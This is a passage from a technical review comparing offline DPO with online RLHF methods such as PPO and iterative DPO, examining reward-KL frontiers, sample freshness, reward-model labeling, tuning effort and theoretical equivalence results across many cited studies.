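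They also fitted the RL formula to win rates, so the formula determines the shape of their curves too. Their introduction cites Rafailov and colleagues as evidence that direct alignment declines more than online methods, but that experiment did not include an online method, so it could not have shown this.

Newer and larger models can decline sharply too. *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026) trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on the Reddit summaries for up to four epochs and compared its summaries with those of the starting model. By the second epoch, DPO's win rate had fallen substantially below 50 percent, so training had made the summaries worse. The RL formula predicts such a loss only when KL exceeds 7.4 times the value at which reward peaks. The paper reports these results by epoch rather than KL, so they don't show whether DPO had drifted that far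 or had become worse than the starting model at a lower KL.

With the same paper's modified loss, the win rate did not fall substantially below 50 percent in the second epoch, so the decline is not equally severe for all offline training. *KL Penalty Control via Perturbation for Direct Preference Optimization* (Lee, Han and colleagues, 2025) also measured KL and found differences between DPO variants. The study trained a 2-billion-parameter model on the Anthropic dialogues at four values of β. A version that adjusts β for each pair reached a higher best win rate than ordinary DPO. Versions that regularly update the reference model drifted further than DPO and could not match the adaptive version at the same KL. The result of comparing PPO with direct alignment could therefore depend on which of these losses is used.

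*Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025), which trained models with both PPO and DPO, reports that DPO outperformed PPO and attributes this to severe overoptimization of PPO's reward model. The paper compares the methods by win rate, so a difference in drift could explain some of the gap. It also argues that DPO has a different problem, overfitting to its training data. Repeated training on the same pairs can't fully explain DPO's decline, though, because Rafailov and colleagues saw quality fall during the first epoch, before their models had trained on any pair twice.

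## Does the advantage come from fresh samples, the reward model or the RL algorithm?

PPO and offline DPO differ in three ways: whether the responses are fresh, whether a learned reward model labels them, and which loss trains the policy. PPO's loss is a policy gradient, which makes a response more likely if its score is above a baseline and less likely if it is below. DPO's loss is contrastive, meaning it compares two responses to the same prompt. Experiments that change one factor at a time can show which one matters.

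Three papers came close to doing this. *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback* (Xiong, Dong and colleagues, 2023) kept the DPO loss and changed where the responses and labels came from. *Asynchronous RLHF* (Noukhovitch, Huang and colleagues, 2024) kept the reward model and changed the loss, then let the responses become out of date. *The Importance of Online Data* (Song, Swamy and colleagues, 2024) added fresh but unlabeled responses to offline DPO, a method called hybrid preference optimization (HyPO). The table also includes the DeepMind comparison of online and offline IPO and the reweighted DPO of Nguyen and colleagues.

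| Combination | Responses | Labels | Loss | Studies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Offline DPO or IPO | Fixed | Dataset | Contrastive | DeepMind, Xiong and colleagues, Song and colleagues, Nguyen and colleagues |
| Offline training on reward-model-labeled samples | Fixed, sampled before training | Learned model | Contrastive | Xiong and colleagues, DeepMind (shuffled data) |
| HyPO | Fixed pairs, plus fresh unlabeled responses | Dataset | Contrastive, plus a KL penalty | Song and colleagues |
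| Iterative DPO | Renewed in rounds | Gold model | Contrastive | Xiong and colleagues |
| Online DPO or IPO | Fresh | Learned model | Contrastive | DeepMind, Noukhovitch and colleagues |
| PPO | Fresh | Learned model | Policy gradient | Noukhovitch and colleagues |
| Policy gradient on a fixed dataset | Fixed | Learned model | Policy gradient | None at matched KL |

Papers define "online" and "offline" differently. Xiong and colleagues call PPO with a fixed reward model offline because it collects no new human labels, even though it samples fresh responses during training.

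### With fresh samples, the loss makes little difference

Noukhovitch and colleagues used the gold-model design on the Reddit summaries, with a gold model of 6.7 billion parameters and a proxy reward model and policy of 410 million each. They trained policies with PPO, online DPO and RLOO, all from the same starting model and with the same proxy. RLOO is a simpler policy-gradient method than PPO because it uses other sampled responses as its baseline instead of training a value function. Each run had 256 steps and used about 131,000 responses.

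The original paper plots the results, and *Trajectory Balance with Asynchrony* (Bartoldson, Venkatraman and colleagues, 2025) lists the values for the runs on fresh samples. The win rate is against human-written summaries, with the gold model as judge.

| Method | Loss | Gold win rate | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | None | 25% | 1.075 |
| Online DPO | Contrastive | 85% | 1.13 |
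| PPO | Policy gradient | 86% | 1.14 |
| RLOO | Policy gradient | 82% | 1.13 |

PPO and online DPO differ by one point, while the two policy-gradient methods differ by four. The values have no error bars, so the order of the methods is uncertain. But the differences are small compared with the gain of about 60 points over the starting model.

Perplexity is an imperfect substitute for KL. Here it is the exponential of the average negative log-probability per token that the starting model gives to the trained model's summaries. For a whole summary,

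$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[-\log\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\right]=\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})+H(\pi)$$

where H(π) is the trained model's entropy, a measure of how varied its summaries are. A model that always wrote the starting model's single most likely summary would have low perplexity, even though its KL could be large. Two methods with equal perplexity therefore have equal KL only if their summaries are also equally varied and equally long.

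Other work also suggests that the loss matters less than the data. *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2025) found that online DPO and GRPO performed comparably, and that both significantly outperformed offline DPO, on a mix of tasks with and without automatically checkable answers. A version of DPO that updated its sampling model less often came close to the fully online methods. These results compare final performance and didn't match KL, so differences in drift could explain part of the gap. In the earlier result from Calandriello and colleagues, a judge strongly preferred online IPO to an RL method, which suggests that the loss does matter, but that comparison didn't match KL either.

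### How fresh do the samples need to be?

Noukhovitch and colleagues varied freshness by having the policy generate N batches of responses at a time, then training on the batches in turn. At N = 1, every update uses fresh responses. At N = 64, the policy generates new responses four times in the run, and the last batch in each set is 63 updates old when training reaches it.

PPO's win rate fell as N grew, although N = 1 and N = 2 gave similar results. But all the PPO runs followed roughly the same curve of win rate against perplexity. Older samples slowed PPO's progress along this curve but didn't visibly lower it.

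This seems to conflict with the DeepMind experiment, in which shuffling the data from an online run worsened the trade-off on most tasks. One possible reason is that the PPO runs with the oldest samples learned very little, so they covered only the beginning of the curve. Their samples were also never more than 63 updates old, whereas heavy shuffling of a 4,000-step run can move a pair by thousands of updates.

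Online DPO was less sensitive to old samples. At N = 4 it reached a higher win rate at lower perplexity than the policy-gradient methods, and at N = 64 it was the only method that still learned a reasonable amount. Online DPO uses two responses per prompt and PPO uses one, so the extra response could have explained the difference. To test this, the researchers fine-tuned on the better of two responses. That method lost much of its performance with old samples, which suggests that the contrastive loss itself helps.

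Importance weights may be part of the explanation. When a policy-gradient method trains on an older policy's responses, it can correct for their age by multiplying each response's contribution by a weight, which is the response's probability under the current policy divided by its probability under the older one. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Stable Asynchrony*, found that with very old samples a few of these weights become so large that their responses dominate each update. The ordinary DPO loss has no such weights. Huang and colleagues made policy-gradient training stable with samples up to 128 steps old, partly by lowering the learning rate when too few responses had most of the total weight.

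Online DPO was more robust to old samples with larger policies, up to 2.8 billion parameters. A larger reward model did not improve this robustness, but it let the policy reach the same win rate at lower perplexity. The quality of the reward model can therefore change the frontier even when the loss and the sampling method stay the same.

Online training can use KL inefficiently if developers optimize it for speed. Training two or three times on each batch produced a higher win rate from the same number of responses, at least for the two smaller models, but the policies drifted further to reach a given win rate. Generating four responses per prompt and training on only the best and worst halved the number of training steps needed for the same win rate, but it also increased drift.

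Training on slightly older responses did no apparent harm in a larger model. Noukhovitch and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter chatbot with online DPO, once on fresh responses and once on responses from one update earlier. Both versions won 57.2 percent of comparisons with human-written answers, at similar KL, and training on the older responses was 38 percent faster.

Bartoldson and colleagues used a different loss, trajectory balance, that can learn from responses by any policy. With two responses per prompt, it reduces, up to a constant factor, to

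$$\left(h-\frac{r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2)}{\beta}\right)^2$$

where h is the log-ratio of y₁ minus that of y₂. This is IPO's squared loss with a different target, the gap between the two rewards divided by β. A reward model supplies the target, so the loss takes into account how much better one response is. It also blurs the distinction between RL and contrastive training.

Trajectory balance reached a win rate of 86 percent at a perplexity of 1.13, about the same as PPO on fresh samples. It used more responses per prompt than the other methods, so the loss alone may not explain its performance. It also needed recent samples. The win rate was 67 percent when the training code chose the newest responses for 40 percent of prompts, 82 percent when it did so for half of them, and 80 percent when it did so for 60 percent.

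Newer RL work on reasoning also finds that training can tolerate old samples. The method in *LLMs Can Learn to Reason Via Off-Policy RL* (2026), which reuses old samples, matched or exceeded GRPO on competition mathematics and coding. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025) compared two ways of training on slightly old responses and found similar final performance but different efficiency. In the more efficient setup, a maximum delay of eight steps worked best. Automatic checks can score many such tasks correctly, so these results provide little evidence about how old samples affect the exploitation of a flawed reward model.

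### Are new gold labels necessary?

Xiong and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter model on prompts from Anthropic's helpfulness data, with a 13-billion-parameter reward model as the gold model. They trained offline DPO on 77,000 gold-labeled pairs. Iterative DPO used 25,000 of those pairs to start, then 52,000 new gold-labeled pairs over three rounds of training. Each new pair combined a response from the latest policy with one from the starting model.

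The online arm therefore received new gold labels, but each arm had 77,000 in total. The online arm's advantage came from using most of its labels on responses from improving policies. In the DeepMind comparison, a proxy labeled the new responses instead.

The experiment also included two methods that used no new gold labels. Rejection sampling optimization (RSO) trains a reward model on the existing preferences and samples many responses from the starting model. It keeps high-scoring responses more often, so that the selected responses resemble the output of the optimal policy. RSO then uses the reward model to label pairs of these responses and trains on the pairs with DPO.

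RSO can run short of usable samples. If the best response to a prompt scores one unit above a typical response and β = 0.1, RSO would accept only about one response in 22,000, by Xiong and colleagues' estimate. Their multi-step version approaches the same target gradually, training a policy at each step and sampling the next responses from it. With 11 steps, it would accept about 40 percent of the responses at each step.

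The table gives the average gold reward of each method's best model on held-out prompts of the same kind and on prompts from another dataset.

| Method | Responses | Labels for DPO training | Same kind of prompts | Other prompts | Average length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Offline DPO | Fixed | Gold model | 2.15 | 1.71 | 241 |
| RSO | One set of new samples | Learned reward model | 2.25 | 1.89 | 275 |
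| Multi-step RSO | Renewed at each step | Learned reward model | 2.59 | 2.41 | 240 |
| Iterative DPO | Renewed each round | Gold model | 2.67 | 2.46 | 263 |

Without any new gold labels, multi-step RSO achieved 85 percent of iterative DPO's gain over offline DPO. Its responses were no longer than offline DPO's, so length can't explain its advantage. Ordinary RSO also used reward-model labels but gained much less. This suggests that the reward model helps most when it labels responses from successively better policies.

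That comparison uses each method's best checkpoint rather than checkpoints at equal KL, but the reward-KL curves are consistent with it. Multi-step RSO had a higher curve than ordinary RSO, and each round of iterative DPO had a higher curve than the one before. The curves support the claim that offline DPO has a lower score at a given KL and a lower peak. They end at each method's highest gold reward, so they don't show which method declines more after its peak.

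The researchers used the gold model to choose the offline DPO checkpoint, so poor checkpoint selection alone does not explain the result. They chose it this way because the checkpoint with the lowest validation loss was usually not the best. The best often came after two or three passes through the data.

Longer responses may explain some of the improvement between rounds of iterative DPO, because the gold model may give them higher scores. Average length rose from 161 in the first round to 243 in the second and 263 in the third. In a larger experiment with a 7-billion-parameter model, the final policy won 30.5 percent of comparisons on a chat benchmark, but 24.2 percent after a correction for length.

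### Fresh responses without labels

Fresh responses from the current policy can help in two ways. A reward model can label them, which gives the policy feedback on its current outputs, and the training code can use them to estimate the current KL. HyPO uses them only to estimate the KL, so it needs no reward model. It trains on offline pairs with the DPO loss and, at each step, samples fresh responses to penalize the reverse KL from the reference policy.

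Song and colleagues tested HyPO on the Reddit summaries with three random seeds per method. After one pass through the data, they measured win rates using GPT-4 as the judge.

| Policy size | Method | Win rate | KL (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4 billion | DPO | 42.2% | 44.9 |
| 1.4 billion | HyPO | 46.4% | 27.1 |
| 2.8 billion | DPO | 44.4% | 69.0 |
| 2.8 billion | HyPO | 50.5% | 49.0 |

HyPO reduced KL by 40 percent for the smaller model and 29 percent for the larger one, while raising the win rate. The improvement in win rate is clearer for the larger model, because the smaller model's gain of four points is only about twice the standard error implied by the variation between seeds.

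These results come from the end of training, so they don't establish that HyPO has the better frontier. DPO often reaches its best quality early in the first epoch on this task. An earlier DPO checkpoint at 27 nats might have matched HyPO's 46.4 percent, in which case the penalty would only have kept the policy from drifting past a good point. Preventing that drift is still useful to a developer who can't identify the best checkpoint.

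Song and colleagues report that HyPO's win rate was still below PPO's in an earlier experiment with a similar setup. They suggest that a learned reward model may generalize better than DPO's implicit one. If so, a better estimate of KL can close only part of the gap, and the rest depends on feedback on new responses.

### Why the KL penalty weakens on old pairs

The squared part of the IPO loss gives the true KL gradient only when both responses come from the current policy. Nguyen and colleagues extend this explanation to DPO by approximating its loss near the reference policy, where βh is small:

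$$-\log\sigma(\beta h)\approx\log 2-\frac{\beta h}{2}+\frac{\beta^2h^2}{8}$$

The squared term has the same role here as in IPO, so offline DPO's control of drift weakens in the same way.

Nguyen and colleagues show that when the reference policy generates the pairs, the gradient of the squared term has two parts. One pulls the log-ratios of those responses back towards zero. The other lowers the probability of the responses in proportion to the forward KL, so it becomes stronger as the policy moves away from the reference. The two parts partly cancel, and neither directly constrains the probability of responses outside the data.

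They checked the mechanism on a problem with four possible responses, where they could calculate the optimal policy at each β. At β = 1, the optimal policy is close to the reference policy. At β = 0.05, it gives almost all the probability to one response that has only a 10 percent probability under the reference policy. The gradients of the squared term and the true KL pointed in similar directions at large β but differed at small β. Sometimes they pointed in opposing directions, so reducing the squared term would have increased KL.

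The remedy described earlier, importance weighting, corrected this mismatch. It multiplies the loss for each pair by

$$w=\min\left(\frac{\pi(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}\cdot\frac{\pi(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l\mid x)},\;\epsilon\right)$$

where ε is the cap on extreme weights. (The paper's formula prints "max" instead of "min", but its text describes an upper limit.) In the four-response problem, the weighted gradient stayed close to the true KL gradient at every β.

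In the summarization experiment at β = 0.01, weighted DPO avoided ordinary DPO's decline and settled at a KL of about 30 nats. At β = 0.1, weighted DPO used more KL than the other methods and had a higher win rate. With the best cap setting, it won about 92 percent of comparisons against the preferred summaries. On Anthropic's dialogue data, it raised the win rate from 71.1 to 74.0 percent with GPT-4 as judge, and from 81.8 to 84.6 percent with a reward model as judge. The dialogue comparison did not match KL.

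The weights probably did not reproduce online training accurately at 30 nats. A policy at that distance gives its typical response about e³⁰, or ten trillion, times the probability that the reference policy does. A dataset with two responses per prompt will almost never contain such a response, and reweighting the dataset cannot add it. The benefit therefore probably came mainly from the weights shrinking, which slows training on outdated pairs.

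### Which factor explains most of the gap?

The advantage seems to come mainly from repeatedly sampling from the improving policy and labelling the new responses. Changing the loss made only a small difference when the samples were fresh, while renewing the samples produced large gains with the same DPO loss. A reward model helps because it can label new responses cheaply, but in Xiong and colleagues' experiment, using one to label a single set of samples brought only a small gain.

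The factors also interact, so no fixed percentage of the gap can be assigned to each. Fresh responses without labels can improve the KL penalty but provide no information about which of those responses are good. Old responses hurt PPO more than online DPO, so the loss matters more when sampling is infrequent. Fresh samples don't guarantee an advantage either, since PPO with the true reward scored below offline DPO in the 2023 sentiment experiment.

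No published experiment appears to train offline DPO, online DPO and PPO from the same labels and compare their gold scores at the same KL in nats, including after the peak. Comparable tests are also missing for policy-gradient training on a completely fixed dataset and for HyPO against PPO. The existing evidence explains much of offline DPO's lower quality, but without these tests we can't tell which factor determines how quickly quality falls after the peak.

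## How much does the result depend on tuning effort?

Researchers rarely tune two methods equally well, so a gap between two reward-KL frontiers can come from uneven tuning rather than from the methods themselves.

### How a larger search raises a frontier

A frontier is the upper edge of a set of points, so adding runs can raise it but never lower it. Some of the rise comes from finding better settings, and the rest comes from measurement error, because the checkpoint with the highest measured score tends to be one whose score was overestimated.

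Suppose that every run of either method has a true win rate of 50 percent at the same KL divergence. The measured win rates have independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 3 percentage points, about what a test on 256 prompts gives. The researchers run one method 3 times and the other 18 times.

| | Best of 3 runs | Best of 18 runs |
|---|---|---|
| True win rate | 50% | 50% |
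| Expected best measured win rate | 52.5% | 55.5% |
| Expected win rate of that run on new prompts | 50% | 50% |

The second method looks 3 points better even though all the runs are equally good. The gap is always about one standard deviation of the noise. Evaluation noise alone, with the 2,048 prompts of the DeepMind comparison, would produce a gap of about one point in favor of the offline arm, which pooled up to 18 configurations. Checkpoints from a single run resemble one another, so 18 of them inflate the gap less than 18 separate runs do.

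Luck can also distort the shape of a single method's curve. If a sweep produces 18 independent checkpoints near 10 nats and only 3 near 40, the upper edge will fall by about 3 points from 10 to 40 nats even if true quality is flat, which could be mistaken for mild overoptimization.

Testing the selected checkpoints again on new prompts removes the luck in the evaluation. To correct for unequal numbers of runs, researchers can estimate what the larger sweep would have found with a smaller budget. If they rank n runs from worst to best, the probability that run i is the best of k runs drawn at random is

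$$\binom{i-1}{k-1}\Big/\binom{n}{k}$$

Weighting each run's score by this probability and summing the results gives the expected best score among k runs. With 18 runs and k = 3, the top run gets a weight of only one sixth.

Selecting checkpoints by gold score causes a separate problem, because a developer usually has no gold score. DPO's training statistics are poor substitutes. In the 63-run offline experiment, Rafailov and colleagues found that, within a given model size, neither the loss nor the accuracy on preference pairs had a clear relationship with win rate. The frontier shows the best DPO can reach, but a developer who picks a checkpoint by its loss may get a much worse one. PPO has the same difficulty, since its proxy score can keep rising while quality falls. A more realistic test would choose each method's checkpoint using the signals available in practice, then measure its gold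 score.

### Careful tuning of PPO on dialogue and code

The 2023 DPO paper had no working PPO model for its dialogue experiment. Rafailov and colleagues tried a public PPO model but found no prompt or sampling temperature at which it beat the 2.8-billion-parameter base model they were using, so they used best-of-128 sampling as a rough substitute for PPO.

*Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?*, by Shusheng Xu, Wei Fu and colleagues, tests what happens when researchers work harder on PPO. They started with a common implementation and a batch of 64 responses, then added three techniques in turn:

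- Advantage normalization. A response's advantage is how much better it scored than PPO's value network predicted. Rescaling the advantages in each batch to a common mean and spread keeps the size of the updates steady.
- A larger batch, 512 responses by default, which makes each update less noisy.
- A moving reference model. The KL penalty compares the policy with a slowly updated average of its own recent versions instead of the original model.

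They trained a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model on Anthropic's dialogues and a 34-billion-parameter Code Llama model on APPS, a set of programming problems at three levels of difficulty. For dialogue, the table gives the average score from a reward model not used in training. For code, it gives the percentage of problems solved within five attempts.

| Model | Dialogue | Introductory code | Interview code | Competition code |
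|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 0.532 | 38.6 | 10.1 | 3.9 |
| Baseline PPO | 0.706 | 18.0 | 2.4 | 1.1 |
| + advantage normalization | 0.716 | 38.1 | 11.4 | 4.6 |
| + larger batch | 0.716 | 42.3 | 14.6 | 7.5 |
| + moving reference | 0.718 | 44.4 | 18.0 | 9.1 |
| DPO | 0.611 | Not tested | Not tested | Not tested |
| Iterative DPO | 0.678 | 34.2 | 9.3 | 3.7 |

On code, the result depended on tuning. Baseline PPO made the model far worse, but fully tuned PPO beat both the starting model and iterative DPO. On dialogue, baseline PPO was already well ahead of DPO, and the three techniques together added only 0.012.

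One poorly chosen setting could have hidden most of PPO's lead over DPO on dialogue. Doubling the KL penalty weight from 0.1 to 0.2 lowered PPO's score from 0.718 to 0.629, close to DPO's 0.611. DPO's score stayed between 0.597 and 0.611 as β varied from 0.05 to 0.2. A stronger penalty should keep PPO closer to its starting model, so PPO's lower score may come from an earlier point on the same reward-KL curve.

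Direct comparisons on dialogue gave a less decisive result than the reward scores. GPT-4 rated PPO's answer above DPO's on 42 of 100 prompts and below it on 30, with no consistent preference on the rest. Chance could produce a margin of that size. Human raters also favored PPO, by 45 percent to 29 percent.

Updating the reference model during PPO training makes drift harder to judge, because two runs with the same penalty weight could end at very different distances from the starting model if only one of them updates the reference. Xu and colleagues don't report those distances.

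The code results are also weak evidence about overoptimization. The reward was 10 if a program passed all its test cases and 0 otherwise, so PPO had no learned proxy to exploit.

DPO failed on CodeContests, a harder set of programming problems. Each model wrote 1,000 programs per problem and submitted 10 that passed the public tests. The starting model solved 15.2 percent of the problems, PPO 22.4 percent and DPO none. After one pass through the data, the DPO model was writing meaningless fragments of code.

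This severe decline doesn't show how good DPO was at its best. In the main experiments, the researchers fixed DPO's learning rate and β (at 0.1) and varied only its batch size. They trained PPO for up to 16 epochs on code and kept the checkpoint that did best on validation problems. An earlier DPO checkpoint, or a lower learning rate, might have avoided the collapse.

### Data cleaning is tuning too

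Xu and colleagues also compared the methods on SafeRLHF, a dataset of responses labeled for helpfulness and safety. They removed some of the response pairs in two stages. Each cell below gives the percentage of safe responses, then a helpfulness score relative to an existing model.

| Training pairs | DPO | PPO |
|---|---|---|
| All pairs | 71.8%, −1.62 | 99.5%, +1.69 |
| Without pairs of two unsafe responses | 80.8%, +2.46 | 92.6%, +5.88 |
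| Also without pairs of two safe responses | 95.8%, −2.86 | 94.9%, −8.04 |

The paper's main comparison is between the worst DPO result and the best PPO result, and PPO does better on both safety and helpfulness. PPO also does better when both methods train on all the preference pairs. But when both train on the fully filtered pairs, DPO is slightly safer and much more helpful, because PPO learned from those pairs to refuse many questions.

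The starting models differed as well. The DPO models in the table began from a model with extra fine-tuning on safe responses, which had raised DPO's safety rate from 55.4 to 71.8 percent. PPO apparently began without this fine-tuning, which raised its safety rate only from 99.5 to 99.6 percent when it was added. PPO was much less sensitive to the starting model, but the two methods didn't share a reference policy from which to measure equal KL.

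### How large is the gap when both methods use the same data?

In *Unpacking DPO and PPO*, Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2024) treated the two methods more equally. They started from Tülu 2, an open model with 13 billion parameters, and used the same preference pairs to train the model with DPO and to train PPO's reward model. They did this for each of five datasets of up to 60,908 pairs and averaged the results of 11 benchmarks by category.

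PPO had the higher average on all five datasets, by 0.1 to 1.2 points. It led by 2.9 points in coding, 2.3 in safety and 1.3 in reasoning, and trailed by 2.5 in truthfulness. Other choices could matter more than the algorithm.

| Change | Effect on the overall average |
|---|---|
| Training DPO on UltraFeedback (AI-labeled pairs) instead of StackExchange (web votes) | +4.3 |
| PPO instead of DPO, averaged over five datasets | +0.7 |
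| A 70-billion-parameter reward model for PPO instead of a 13-billion one | +0.6 |
| Adding mathematics and coding prompts to PPO with the larger reward model | −0.4 |

When Ivison and colleagues used the two reward models to pick the best of 16 responses, the larger one raised the average score by 10.3 points over the starting model and the smaller one by 5.8. Surprisingly, little of that advantage carried over to general performance when they trained with PPO, although accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, rose from 53 to 58 percent. Accuracy reached 62 percent with prompts from GSM8K's own training set. Unlike offline DPO, PPO can train on extra prompts without preference labels for them.

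The larger reward model also made PPO easier to tune. Overall performance dropped sharply with the smaller one as the researchers weakened the KL penalty, whereas PPO worked with a weaker penalty when it used the larger one, doing best at a weight of 0.0325 instead of 0.05. Using the same weight for all reward models would therefore have put the larger one at a disadvantage.

The best stopping point depended on the benchmark. In a three-epoch PPO run with the larger reward model, the score on AlpacaEval 2, where an AI judge compares answers, kept rising. Accuracy on IFEval, which checks whether a model follows precise instructions, peaked after half an epoch, and accuracy on GSM8K, a math benchmark, peaked after one. Weakening the penalty similarly improved AlpacaEval 2 scores and worsened math performance. Whether a run appears overoptimized can therefore depend on which benchmark is used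 as the gold score.

Both head-to-head papers compare chosen models without matching their KL divergence. They provide evidence that PPO can produce the better final model, but not that it loses less quality at equal KL.

The two studies also disagree on a recipe for PPO. Both normalize advantages, but Ivison and colleagues kept the reference model fixed and got their best results with batches of 64. Generating 512 responses at a time cut their training from 60 hours to 12 but lowered the average score from 61.7 to 61.1. They still updated the model on 64 responses at a time, so some of the responses came from an earlier version of the model. In Xu and colleagues' experiments, larger batches also meant more responses per update, which may be why they helped.

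The best KL penalty weight doesn't carry over between projects because it depends on the scale of the reward model's scores. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) reports that human ratings of InstructGPT models were best at weights of about 0.01 to 0.02 and poor at 0 and 2.

### DPO needs tuning too

DPO has a reputation for needing little tuning, partly because β has a simple meaning, with a smaller value allowing more drift from the reference model. *Disentangling Optimization Scale from Preference Scale in DPO* (Kruzhilov, 2026) shows that β also changes the size of each training step, so a smaller value can instead lead to less drift.

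The slope of the DPO loss with respect to h, the gap between the two log-ratios, is

$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial h}=-\beta\,\sigma(-\beta h)$$

At the start of training h is zero, so the slope has size β/2. Making β ten times smaller makes the first step ten times smaller too, if the optimizer uses the gradient as it is. Suppose that training effectively stops once the slope falls below some small value τ. Setting the two equal gives the gap at which a run stops:

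$$h^*=\frac{1}{\beta}\log\left(\frac{\beta}{\tau}-1\right)$$

For β up to 2τ, the slope is too small from the beginning and the model barely moves. As β increases further, drift rises to a maximum at about β = 4.6τ and then falls. A smaller β produces more drift, as the usual interpretation predicts, only when β is above about 4.6τ.

Kruzhilov tested how KL changes with β on a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, with five random seeds in the main sweep. KL was 0.83 nats per token at β = 0.002 and 0.54 at β = 0.01, but at values of β below 0.002 the model stayed close to its reference. The fitted τ was about 0.0006, which puts the maximum KL near β = 0.003.

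These runs used plain gradient descent. Most DPO training uses optimizers such as AdamW, which rescale each step by the recent size of the gradient. This cancels much of the effect unless β is very small. The 2023 sentiment sweep used a similar optimizer and no β below 0.05, so this problem probably barely affected its frontier. But a sweep that extends to very small β at one learning rate may never reach high KL, in which case the plot would not show DPO's decline.

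The problem can't be seen in the loss, because the loss depends only on the product βh. Kruzhilov found runs with almost identical loss curves whose KL differed several-fold. The proposed fix is a rescaled loss that has the same optimum as DPO's but in which β no longer directly changes the step size.

The double role of β also affects methods that adjust it for each pair. Lee and colleagues explain that raising β enlarges a pair's gradient, so their method takes larger steps on pairs that the model cannot clearly rank. An earlier method, β-DPO, adjusts β in the opposite direction. Some of the difference between such methods may therefore come from which pairs get larger steps rather than from better control of drift.

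A fairer sweep varies the learning rate together with β. *The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur* (2025) uses up to four learning rates at every β, keeps the one with the highest win rate, and plots KL against a length-corrected win rate on AlpacaEval 2. Choosing by win rate discards runs with slightly lower quality but much lower KL, which may also belong on the frontier. For DPO and IPO on Llama models, the paper skips the lowest planned rate because performance had worsened steadily as the rate fell from 10⁻⁶ to 5 × 10⁻⁷. The best results therefore came from the top of the range, and a higher rate might have improved them.

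The right training length is equally uncertain. Ivison and colleagues trained DPO for three epochs at β = 0.01, the best of the three β values they tried. In Rafailov and colleagues' offline experiment, weakly constrained models performed best after a quarter of an epoch. The learning rates, models and datasets differed, so neither training length is a general rule.

### Which method received more tuning?

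The table covers the main comparisons in this literature. Each row lists what the researchers varied, the number of runs or seeds if the paper reports it, and which method the imbalance favors.

| Study | Reward-model RL or online arm | Direct alignment or offline arm | Imbalance favors | Better result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rafailov and colleagues (2023), sentiment | Four target KLs, plus further tuning of unstated extent | Four values of β; 22 runs across all methods | PPO, if either | DPO |
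| Wang and colleagues, sentiment | Four penalty weights in each of two versions | β fixed at 0.1 | PPO | DPO |
| Amini and colleagues (2024), sentiment | 16 penalty weights, two seeds each | 11 values of β, three seeds each | Neither | Depends on the measure |
| *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms* | One configuration, partly tuned in earlier work | Up to 18 configurations | Offline | Online |
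| Xu and colleagues | Three added techniques, four penalty weights, best validation checkpoint | Batch size, three values of β | PPO | PPO, in most tests |
| Ivison and colleagues | Four penalty weights, batch size and epochs in pilot runs | Three values of β and three learning rates in pilot runs | Neither clearly | PPO, slightly |

Other major studies each tuned only one family. Gao and colleagues varied the KL penalty, the reward model and the amount of data for PPO. Monteiro Paes and colleagues ran 13 or 15 configurations each of PPO and GRPO. Rafailov and colleagues (2024) trained each of their 63 direct alignment configurations once. Because each study covers only one family, unequal tuning between families can't bias its results, but a comparison of curves from different studies would also reflect all their differences in tuning.

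Unequal tuning effort weakens a result most when it favors the winner. The DeepMind result is stronger because online training won with the smaller search. The lead that Xu and colleagues found for PPO is more doubtful, especially on CodeContests, where DPO had no comparable choice of checkpoints. Ivison and colleagues ran the most even of the comparisons between tuned PPO and DPO on general tasks, and they also found the smallest lead for PPO.

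Tuning PPO and DPO with the same number of runs wouldn't guarantee equal effort, because PPO has more settings and the same number of runs covers fewer of the possible combinations. Equal computing time would favor DPO, since each of its runs is shorter. In the experiments by Ivison and colleagues, PPO took about 60 hours and training its reward model took about 10 more, while DPO took 9. A developer could try seven or eight DPO configurations in the time of one complete PPO run.

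## What does theory predict about which method should win?

Uneven tuning wouldn't matter if both methods always reached their best possible result. Theoretical papers start with that ideal case, in which reward-model RL and DPO can be equivalent. They then compare how much each method's results worsen when a network can't represent the right answer or when preference data is scarce.

### When both routes share the same optimum

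*All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2025) starts from the puzzle that online training with a learned reward model usually beats offline DPO on the same preference pairs, even though the reward model adds no new human judgments. The same puzzle arose in the DeepMind comparison.

Their main theorem states that the two routes have the same set of optimal policies under these assumptions:

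- The reward model and the policy can express the same reward functions, counting the policy's log-probabilities as an implicit reward.
- Every stage of training reaches its exact optimum.
- In the version with a reference policy, the network can also represent the best-fitting policies that an unrestricted search would find.

The theorem holds no matter how few pairs there are or which responses they contain. But a small dataset may leave many policies equally good, and the theorem doesn't determine which one each method will find.

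### Why a reward may be easier to learn than a policy

Swamy and colleagues then tested the prediction on the Reddit summaries, using Pythia models. The reward model and the offline DPO policy started from the same checkpoint and learned from the same pairs. The online arm also used the DPO loss. For each post, the policy generated 25 summaries, the reward model ranked them, and the highest-ranked and lowest-ranked formed a new training pair. The policy generated these summaries before each round of training, so the method is closer to iterative DPO than to fully online training.

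The revised version of *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* lists win rates against human-written summaries, judged by GPT-4o and averaged over three seeds.

| Training | 1.4 billion parameters | 2.8 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | 26.2% | 30.5% |
| Offline DPO | 49.7% | 54.9% |
| Offline DPO, two passes | 52.2% | Not listed |
| Online round from the reference policy | 56.1% | 60.8% |
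| Online round from the offline DPO policy | 59.3% | 59.4% |

Contrary to the theorem's prediction, the online arm won by about six points with the same number of training steps. However, the two arms were not compared at equal KL divergence. Also, when the online round started from the DPO policy, its penalty measured drift from that policy, so the model could move further from the original one.

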